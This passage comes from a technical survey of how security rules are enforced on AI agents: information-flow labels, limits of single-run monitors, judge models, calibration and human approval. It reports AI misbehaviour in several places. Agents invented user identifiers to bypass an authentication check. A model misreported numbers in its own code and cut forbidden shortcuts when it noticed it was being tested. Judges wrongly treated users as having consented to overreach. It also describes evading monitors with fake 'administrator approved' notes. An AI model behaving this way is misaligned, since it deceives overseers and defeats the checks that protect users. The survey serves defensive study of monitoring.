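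Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as public by default, so the company would have to change that setting to meet the condition in the last row.

### Hiding data from the model

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, reduces false blocks by keeping restricted data out of the prompt. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the prompt's, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can ask to send the variable's contents to the payroll manager without reading them, so its prompt keeps the same label. TACIT's wrapper and CaMeL's second model serve a similar purpose.

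If a task requires understanding the hidden text, FIDES can pass the text to a separate model that has no tools and store the answer in another variable. Sometimes the main model needs the answer to decide what to do next. For example, it may need to know whether an email contains a meeting request. The harness can then restrict the answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. The company may decide to let the main model act on such an answer, since it carries at most one bit of information, but many yes-or-no answers together can reveal a lot.

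Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also used integrity labels, which work like confidentiality labels but record whether a stranger could have written the data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
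| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The team counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against either agent with them. Hiding data therefore recovered some of the lost tasks but didn't improve security. In travel, the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, but GPT-4o did worse when data was hidden because it had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

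These results are mainly about integrity labels. In the tests, FIDES hid data only if it was less trustworthy than the prompt, not if it was more confidential. Enforcing R5 this way could have larger or smaller drawbacks than those seen in the tests.

### How far labels spread

Researchers call the gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of agents that share a task. Once an agent called a sensitive tool or received confidential data, its label became confidential permanently. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced confidential data or came after the agent's label had become confidential, because a gate might block these calls.

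In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication, because the coordinator picks up labels from everything it forwards. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But monitoring direct links between all agents takes a lot of work, since 5 agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190.

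Even with ideal connections, labels spread widely. The simulation used randomly generated tasks and no language model, so its percentages don't predict how many calls a real company would have to block. It does show that rearranging agents can't solve the problem if nothing ever lowers a label.

Lowering a label is called declassification. For example, the company could let a manager release a particular email, or use a program that removes salary figures from a report. The safety of the release then depends on the manager's judgement or on the program working correctly.

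Another approach is to label more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that it needs only their labels. *GIF* instead measures how much information flows from an input to the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a prompt to label separately as an open challenge.

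### Labels for shell commands

To update labels correctly, the harness must determine what each action does. This is difficult for shell commands because their effects may be hard to infer from their text. Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Tether, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system to observe its effects.

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer that stores all file changes separately from the real files.
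2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A local proxy holds any outgoing web request.
3. It translates the system calls into a sequence of 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It updates the labels and checks each action against the rules. If the rules allow everything, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

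In the example of the two identical uploads, the inventory starts with the label "sensitive" and the status report with the label "public". Only public files may go to the website.

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Block | Sensitive |

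The result would be the same if the agent first copied the inventory to a temporary file, because the label follows each copy. Copying a file doesn't change the label of the agent's own prompt, since the model never receives the contents. Printing the file does change that label, and the full policy takes it into account when the agent sends data out.

Tether checks a command after running it but before its effects become permanent, so it has information that no static analysis of the command's text could provide. This approach works less well for network requests, because the command often needs a real reply before it can continue. Once the proxy has forwarded a request, Tether can't take it back if a later part of the command breaks a rule.

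System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them. This conservative assumption causes false blocks. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files even if it finds nothing in them, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

### How often Tether blocks harmless work

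Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%) in MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) in LinuxArena, which covers software engineering. It also stopped all 344 runs that contained an attack.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not called for, and 7 involved contact with undeclared websites. The policy forbids both, so a company might want those blocks. Tether blocked the other 17 because of reads of sensitive files, such as the broad searches described above.

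These figures cover only runs that the researchers call "in-scope". They excluded runs they could not replay and runs in which the agent used a database or started a background process. Tether can detect and block both activities, but it can't yet track data through them, so a company would have to forbid them or accept a gap in tracking. The figures also exclude attacks that only someone who understands the content could recognise. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require this kind of judgement.

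The false-block rates may also be higher on new tasks. The team refined its policy by testing it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, and set the labels and permitted websites separately for each task.

Tether's policy has 24 rules, enough for a mistake to go unnoticed, so the team used the proof language Lean to verify seven guarantees. One is that sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services. Another is that data labeled "secret" never enters the agent's prompt if the prompt contains none at the start. The proofs cover permitted action sequences of any length, so these guarantees are checked before execution, even though the policy is enforced at runtime.

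The proofs start from Tether's 11 kinds of action and assume that Tether has translated the system calls into them correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random file operations, carrying them out in many different ways and comparing the results with the expected labels. They fixed the bugs they found, but the tests don't prove that none remain.

### Noninterference

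Under R6, the meeting times the assistant offers must not depend on why a slot is busy. If the assistant reads "hospital stay" and offers the following week, the reason has influenced its choice even though it has not copied the reason into its reply. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot precisely rule out such influences. FIDES has the same limitation. It controls direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

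Denning's original model provided labels but no formal definition of information flow, as *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) notes. The usual definition of security is now noninterference, which requires that confidential inputs have no effect on public outputs. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) expresses this as a rule that any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) showed that rules about single runs cannot express secure information flow.

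Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference in FIDES but rejected it as too restrictive. The gate would essentially have to block every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential, which for email is R3. So R3 is a crude substitute for R5, but a gate would need something like it to exclude every influence of a confidential file.

Full noninterference is also stricter than R6, because the assistant is allowed to reveal that a slot is taken. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give a definition that permits this, using a scheduling assistant as their example. For any two runs t and t′:

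If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The public input, such as the colleague's request, is low(t), and the private calendar is hi(t). The function D keeps only what the assistant may reveal: whether each slot is free. The assistant's reply is obs(t), and α picks out the parts that matter, such as the times it offers and any reason it gives. In words, if two calendars have the same free slots, the same request must lead to the same offer. The company has to choose D and α, which can take a lot of judgement in more complicated tasks.

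### Why a monitor of single runs cannot detect a violation

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it cannot detect any violation of this rule.

1. Take any run t, and imagine an assistant that can produce only this run.
2. The only pair to compare is t with itself. The two offers are identical, so this assistant obeys the rule.
3. Blocking t would therefore be a false alarm, and the monitor must allow it.
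4. Since t could be any run, the monitor must allow every run, including those of an assistant that breaks the rule.

The argument also holds for real assistants, which have more than one possible run. An assistant could offer Tuesday afternoon whether it ignores the reasons or uses them, and the run would look the same. A smarter monitor would help only if it could work out what the assistant would have done with a different calendar. For a language model, this would mean predicting its behaviour from its weights.

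The proof allows monitors that raise false alarms. For example, a gate could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but the assistant would then be useless for scheduling.

The company could also give the assistant less freedom by requiring it to always offer the earliest free slot. A gate can then work out the correct answer from the free slots alone and block any other. This stricter rule is a safety property, and it guarantees R6 if the gate also fixes the wording of the reply. But the assistant can no longer choose a time that suits the user better. Pandey and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can break a rule like R6 only if the permitted information doesn't fully determine what it discloses.

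### Agents that behave randomly

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs can differ even if the reason had no influence. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between two free slots reveals nothing about the calendar, but the rule above would forbid it. For agents that choose randomly, the rule should be that the probability of each offer must not depend on the reason. Similarly, *PACE* (2026) allows a secret to change the distribution of an agent's outputs by at most a small amount δ.

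The impossibility result applies here too. Suppose a monitor sees an assistant offer Tuesday afternoon. The coin-tossing assistant could have made this offer, but so could an assistant that offers Tuesday afternoon only when the calendar entry is a dentist's appointment. The monitor is wrong about the first assistant if it blocks the offer, and misses the second assistant's violation if it allows it.

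Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit that also applies to monitors that raise false alarms. Let P₀ be the distribution of runs from a compliant system and P₁ the distribution from one that leaks. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of leaking runs that the monitor blocks and the share of compliant runs that it allows. For any monitor of single runs:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

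The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of runs. If a compliant assistant offers the following week in 50% of its runs and a leaking one does so in 60%, and the runs are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1. Even the best monitor can then classify only 55% of runs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some leaks are much easier to detect, such as the assistant mentioning the hospital in its reply.

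### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models behave as the theorem predicts. They wrote ten scheduling scenarios, each with a pair of runs that differed only in the hidden reason and the time offered. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each step of these runs separately. Each model judged every scenario three times, for 30 trials per model.

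Eight of the nine judges never blocked a step in these trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials in which the assistant offered the same time whatever the reason. All nine blocked an obvious violation, an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider, in every trial. The judges could therefore block violations, but nothing in the individual steps justified blocking them.

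Given both runs side by side, eight of the judges detected the violation in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17, so a judge may miss a difference even when it has the necessary information. Pandey and colleagues report no similar test on harmless pairs, so their results don't show how often the judges would raise false alarms.

They also reviewed the published designs of six existing safeguards, including CaMeL and FIDES, without running them. None of the six compares two runs.

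### A failure that one run does reveal

Some rules about what an agent discloses can be checked on a single run. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the user had agreed to let the agent disclose a limited amount of calendar information. Each disclosure was allowed on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. An agent using the model Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs, while one using Gemma-4 never did.

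A monitor can detect this violation in a single run by adding up the disclosures, just as the gate for R4 adds up payments. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose hardly helped, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A "composition-aware" guard, which kept a running total, prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs in two control groups.

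The 22 failures are therefore not evidence that agents break rules like R6. Pandey and colleagues tested that separately by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 calendars with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy times. They found no leak in 80 trials, which is statistically compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%.

An early analysis of the same experiment mistakenly reported a leak. The team read the replies and found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The analysis software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. This error came from a poor choice of α, the function that picks out which parts of a reply matter.

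### Running the agent on paired inputs

A company can run a similar test before deployment by preparing two calendars that differ only in the reason for a busy slot, sending the assistant the same request with each, and comparing the offers. During operation, the company could repeat a real request with an altered calendar, but the second run would need simulated tools to avoid sending another email or making another payment.

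If the assistant were deterministic, one pair with different offers would prove a violation. With a random assistant, the company must first measure how much the offers vary between identical inputs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) calls this level of variation the floor, and counts only larger differences as evidence of influence.

Small influences take many runs to detect. Xu proves that detecting a difference of ε between the two distributions takes a number of runs per condition proportional to 1/ε². Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point therefore takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting a difference of 10 points. No number of runs can prove that there is no influence, because one too small to detect could always remain.

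The company also has to decide what to compare. If it compares only the times offered, it will miss a reason revealed in the wording, but comparing the full text will cause false alarms over harmless rewording. Xu measured this trade-off by having seven language models judge pairs of responses from a simulated service that sometimes revealed one customer's data to another.

| Comparison | Leaks detected in the requested information | Leaks detected elsewhere in the response | False alarms |
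|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested information | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole response | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The problem gets worse as responses become longer and more varied. If a tester compares several features of a response, and feature j differs harmlessly between two runs with probability qⱼ, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

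With five features that each vary independently 20% of the time, the chance that at least one varies is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Comparing meanings rather than exact words reduces the variation. For example, software can extract the date and time from each offer, so that "Tuesday at 2" and "2 p.m. on Tuesday" count as the same.

Asking a judge model to imagine the second run doesn't work. Xu tried this with models up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy rose to 90.0% with a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. These models are old, but newer ones would have the same problem, because an imagined run provides no new evidence about what the system would do.

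Paired tests also cover only the cases someone thought to try. Xu adds that a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean result in those runs does not establish how the system generally behaves.

### Ruling out an influence before the run

A static check can avoid these difficulties, because it can examine all the runs of a program together. Denning and Denning used this in 1977 in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. They described an addition to ordinary compilers that can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Suppose a scheduling program contains these lines:

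```
if reason == "hospital stay":
    offer = "next week"
else:
    offer = "Tuesday afternoon"
```

A monitor that follows only direct copies reports no violation, because neither offer contains text from the calendar. A static checker can examine both branches and determine that `reason` controls which one runs. It therefore gives `offer` the same label as `reason` and rejects the program if it sends `offer` to a colleague.

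For rules like R6, a check before the run can thus provide a guarantee that no monitor of single runs can match without false alarms. But the static check is conservative, so it would reject the program even if both branches offered Tuesday afternoon and the reason made no difference.

This works only for code the checker can read. If the assistant itself chooses the time, the choice depends on the model's weights, and no line of code contains the condition. *PACE* similarly notes that an analysis of a tool's code need not cover how the agent chooses the tool's inputs. For agent-written code, TACIT's types can prevent a script from revealing a wrapped reason, but they can't remove the influence of a reason the model has already read.

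The most reliable solution is still a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy". The model may choose at random, but without the reasons in its prompt, the probability of each offer can't depend on them. An engineer can therefore establish R6 before the run without analysing the model, collecting statistics or comparing replies. Pandey and colleagues mention this kind of prevention and note that the agent loses any benefit of the withheld information. They argue for investing in monitors that compare runs and in offline audits.

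The company may still want an assistant that knows the reasons, so that it can, for example, remind the user to leave early for the hospital. It could then use secure multi-execution, which runs two copies of a program. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that one copy receives the real secrets and the other default values instead. The company would use the first copy for private reminders and the second for replies to colleagues. The second copy never has the reasons, so nobody needs to compare the two, but the company has to run the assistant twice.

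In both designs, the engineer must ensure that the agent can't learn the reason from another source. The office assistant also reads the user's email, so it would learn from a hospital confirmation what the calendar tool had left out. The company can avoid this by having a separate agent do the scheduling, with access only to the colleague's request and the list of free slots. That agent will sometimes offer worse times, because it can't tell that the entry on Tuesday at ten is a coffee break the user would gladly move.

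## Rules that depend on meaning or intent

R7 forbids the assistant from sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. When the assistant asks to send an email, the gate already has the address and the complete text, so waiting longer would give it nothing more to check. It can look up the address on the list and get a definite answer, but there is no exact test for whether the text contains personal data.

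Software can search for patterns such as phone numbers, but a ten-digit order number may match the same pattern. The sentence "our new accountant starts late because of her surgery" contains no number or name, but it identifies someone to any reader who knows the company. Whether a text is personal depends partly on what its readers already know, which the trace doesn't record. The engineer who tests the assistant before deployment, the gate, and the auditor who reads the email a week later therefore all have to estimate whether it is personal.

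### Replacing meaning with structure

The company can avoid the estimate by enforcing a stricter rule that the assistant may email only people on the approved list. This rule is a conservative approximation of R7 because every email that breaks R7 also breaks the stricter rule, and a gate can enforce it exactly. But it also stops the assistant from sending a lunch order to a new caterer. A milder version lets the assistant send unlisted recipients one of a few fixed messages with no free text, such as "We have paid your invoice".

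Another substitute is for the harness to label everything from the personnel files as personal and keep anything derived from it away from unlisted recipients. This guarantees R7 only if the labels cover every source of personal data, and they would miss a stranger's email, which may mention an illness. To be safe, the company would have to label all incoming email as personal, but then the assistant could hardly reply to unlisted senders.

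Some rules have no useful structural substitute. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant must not deceive its user. Almost any sentence can deceive if it is false or leaves out something important, so the only structural rule that excludes deception would forbid the assistant to write to the user at all. The harness can report individual facts itself, for example by showing the bank's confirmation next to the model's "The invoice is paid". But it can't do this for a summary of ten suppliers' offers, because the model has to decide what to mention.

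*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case that shows how hard deception can be to spot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its own code, and the differences changed what the code did. An automated grader had marked these runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. Once someone has thought of this trick, a program can compare the stated numbers with the code, but nobody can list all the comparisons that enforcing a general ban on deception would require.

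### What clean test runs show

If an engineer can't prove that the assistant obeys a rule, testing can still limit how often it is likely to break it. Suppose the assistant violates R7 in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that n independent test runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

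The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the company then uses the assistant for 10,000 runs a day, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to 100 violations a day. To lower the bound to one violation a day, the engineer would need 30,000 clean runs.

The calculation assumes independent test runs, but repeated tests often aren't independent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on recent Claude models in "auto mode", in which a judge reviews Claude Code's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If all the attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But attempts at the same scenario are likely to have similar results, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent,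 the bound is about 4%.

The test runs must also resemble the real ones, with the same model, tools and kinds of request. Attackers undermine this assumption by looking for cases the tests left out. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who targets the current one may do better.

Models that recognise tests weaken the assumption further. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test was linked to a choice the model made. In a tentative experiment by peralice, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%.

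Finally, the bound holds only if the tester notices every violation, and detecting violations of R7 again requires an estimate. If reviewers miss a fraction m of violations, the bound rises to about 3/(n(1 − m)). With 300 runs and reviewers who miss one violation in five, the bound is 1.25% instead of 1%.

### False blocks and misses

At runtime, a gate for R7 can use a judge, which is a model or classifier that scores how likely each email is to break the rule. The gate blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold. Ray's theorem about exact enforcement assumes reliable facts, so it doesn't cover this gate. Ray therefore analyses judges statistically, using R7's counterpart as the example.

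Suppose a judge gives emails to unlisted recipients one of three scores.

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 20% of the violations and blocks 5% of the harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. Blocking a random fraction of the medium-scoring emails gives rates in between. For example, blocking half of them makes both rates 12.5%.

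No other use of these scores does better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule divides how common each score is among violations by how common it is among harmless cases, and blocks the scores with the highest ratios first. Here the ratios are 16, 1 and 1/16. Ray points out that this limit applies to every rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information. To do better, the company needs a judge that extracts more from the email or has additional information.

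When violations are rare, even a gate with a low false-block rate can block more harmless actions than violations. If 100 of 10,000 such emails break R7, a gate that blocks only high-scoring emails stops 80 violations and 495 harmless emails.

Extra information about a tool call helps a judge model only if the model can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the call cannot distinguish the two. When judges were also shown the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

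### How errors add up over a run

An agent may make hundreds of calls, so small error rates matter. If every one of H calls is a violation and the judge misses each independently with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With β = 5% and 20 calls, this is 64%. This assumes the agent breaks the rule on every call, which is an extreme case but describes an attacker who keeps trying. If each call breaks the rule only with probability q, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ, which is about 1% when q = 1%.

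False blocks add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 55% of runs with 200 harmless calls.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misinterprets a phrase may make the same mistake every time the phrase appears, so the formulas are more useful for illustrating the problem than for predicting error rates.

### Setting the threshold from known violations

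Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that guarantees a limit on the average miss rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. The company collects n known violations and has the judge score them. If each run has H calls and at most a fraction δ of runs may be unsafe, the threshold is the ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋-th smallest score, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The gate blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold.

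For example, with 99 known violations, one call per run and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. If a new violation is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

With 20 calls per run, the target for each call drops to 0.25%, and the formula gives the "zeroth" score, which doesn't exist, so the gate has to block everything. The company would need at least 399 known violations to avoid this. Alternatively, it can calibrate on whole recorded runs. It then doesn't have to divide the target by the number of calls, but future runs must resemble the recorded ones.

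The guarantee covers only misses, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. When Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 injected ones from AgentDojo, all 23 thresholds blocked everything at a 5% target. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target and Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left 17 or 18.

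At a 10% target, calibration did produce usable thresholds for some judges, but they blocked many harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of the harmless instructions. None of the other 22 judges, which included larger commercial models, was significantly better than Gemma at distinguishing violations from harmless instructions. The test may understate what good judges can do, because they were given only the instruction and not the rest of the run. Some of the injected goals look harmless unless it is clear that a stranger wrote them.

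Calibration also fails if attackers change how violations look. Ray added a short note to each violation, stating that an administrator had approved it, and left the threshold at the middle of the scale. Miss rates rose significantly for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The note seemed to make Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to flag violations. They missed 14.3% instead of more than a quarter, but with 35 violations this could be chance.

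If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each call by at most η, the share of unsafe runs can rise from δ to δ + Hη. The company can compensate by subtracting η from its target for each call, but this requires a proven upper limit on η, and testing suffixes provides only a lower limit, no matter how many the company tries.

### What the agent does after a block

All these calculations assume the agent's requests are fixed, but an agent whose request is rejected usually tries something else. Suppose two agents behave identically until a gate blocks them, and then one gives up while the other proposes a new violation. They look the same in recordings made without a gate, although a gate has to do more to control the second. Ray uses this example to prove that a gate's performance can't in general be worked out from such recordings and the judge's error rates.

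A gate can also block fewer harmless requests if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a small mathematical model by Ray, the agent may try once more after a block. The second request is a violation in 60% of cases if the first one looked suspicious but in only 2% if it did not, and the judge gives it the same score either way. To keep unsafe runs to 5%, a gate that uses the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless requests per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

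Ray then ran an agent with a 7-billion-parameter model on 949 AgentDojo tasks that contained attacks, with two judges as gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped more attacks because it blocked almost everything. In the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge, which had a higher threshold, blocked far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

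In a paired repeat of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 5 as direct evidence that being blocked can steer an agent into a different attack. But some of them may be noise, because the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 between two rounds of the same runs, both without a gate.

Other small models also coped badly with blocks. Enforcement left few tasks completed safely in the τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues describe, which used models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) reports that agents recovered from at most 21% of blocks, and from almost none in the complex retail tasks. In most of the tasks they completed unsafely, the agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A gate that compared identifiers with the customer database would catch this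 exactly, without a judge.

### A stronger judge in a commercial product

The judge in Claude Code's auto mode is a much larger model and works under realistic conditions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the judge. For other actions, such as shell commands, the model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

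| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most false blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

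In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The rule "do only what the user authorised" depends on intent, just as R7 depends on meaning. If the office assistant's user writes "Sort out my inbox", nobody can tell from the words alone whether that includes unsubscribing from a supplier's newsletter.

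The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. The judge detected less overreach when Anthropic left the agent's text in, even though in theory more information can't make the best possible judge worse. Without the user's messages, the judge missed even fewer violations but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

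Many other monitors read the agent's reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring work are weakening in new models.

More facts about the environment did help the judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, and Anthropic then gave the judge information such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The judge's contribution to the perfect result in the Trajectory Labs test is less clear, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without the judge.

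After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits how often an agent can retry, but a forbidden action may still get through within three attempts. If the judge had an independent 17% chance of missing each violation, an agent that made three forbidden requests would get at least one through 43% of the time.

### Predicting violations before they happen

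A judge evaluates the current action, whereas *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026; originally called Pro2Guard) estimates how likely the rest of the run is to stay safe. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
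2. Software counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. If the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. A small correction keeps possible but unobserved moves from getting a probability of zero.
3. During a run, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
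4. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. With a threshold of 90% and an estimate of 86%, it might add a warning to the model's prompt or stop the run.

In tests with simulated household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Stopping the run reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. The model may ignore the warnings. In driving simulations, which did not involve a language model, the monitor predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance without false alarms.

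The method can guarantee, with high confidence, that the estimated probability is close to the true one. The number of recorded steps needed for this guarantee grows with the square of a factor measuring how much small errors in the individual moves can distort the final result. In the driving tests, this factor was between 10 million and 100 million, so the full guarantee was not feasible. The team recorded 30 runs per scenario, which it acknowledges is far too few to certify the model.

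For the office assistant, prediction could help with R8. A gate can't guarantee that a receipt follows every payment, but the company could learn from past runs that receipts rarely follow once the assistant has moved on to another supplier, and remind it in time. Prediction would help less with R7, because the facts that define the states would have to include whether a draft contains personal data. The monitor would need a judge to determine that, and the judge's errors would make the forecasts less reliable. A model learned from ordinary runs is also of little use for predicting a run in which an attacker has redirected the agent.

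### Human approval

A person is better than a pattern search at identifying what an email means, and may know, for example, that the new accountant's surgery is private. When software can't decide, the usual fallback is therefore to ask a person, which works only if they read what they approve.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode judge blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

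Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the difference is large. The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the judge had allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

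Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews when short of time. A system that learns from past approvals may therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as real consent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers read less closely as the number of requests grows, but leaves this for later studies to test.

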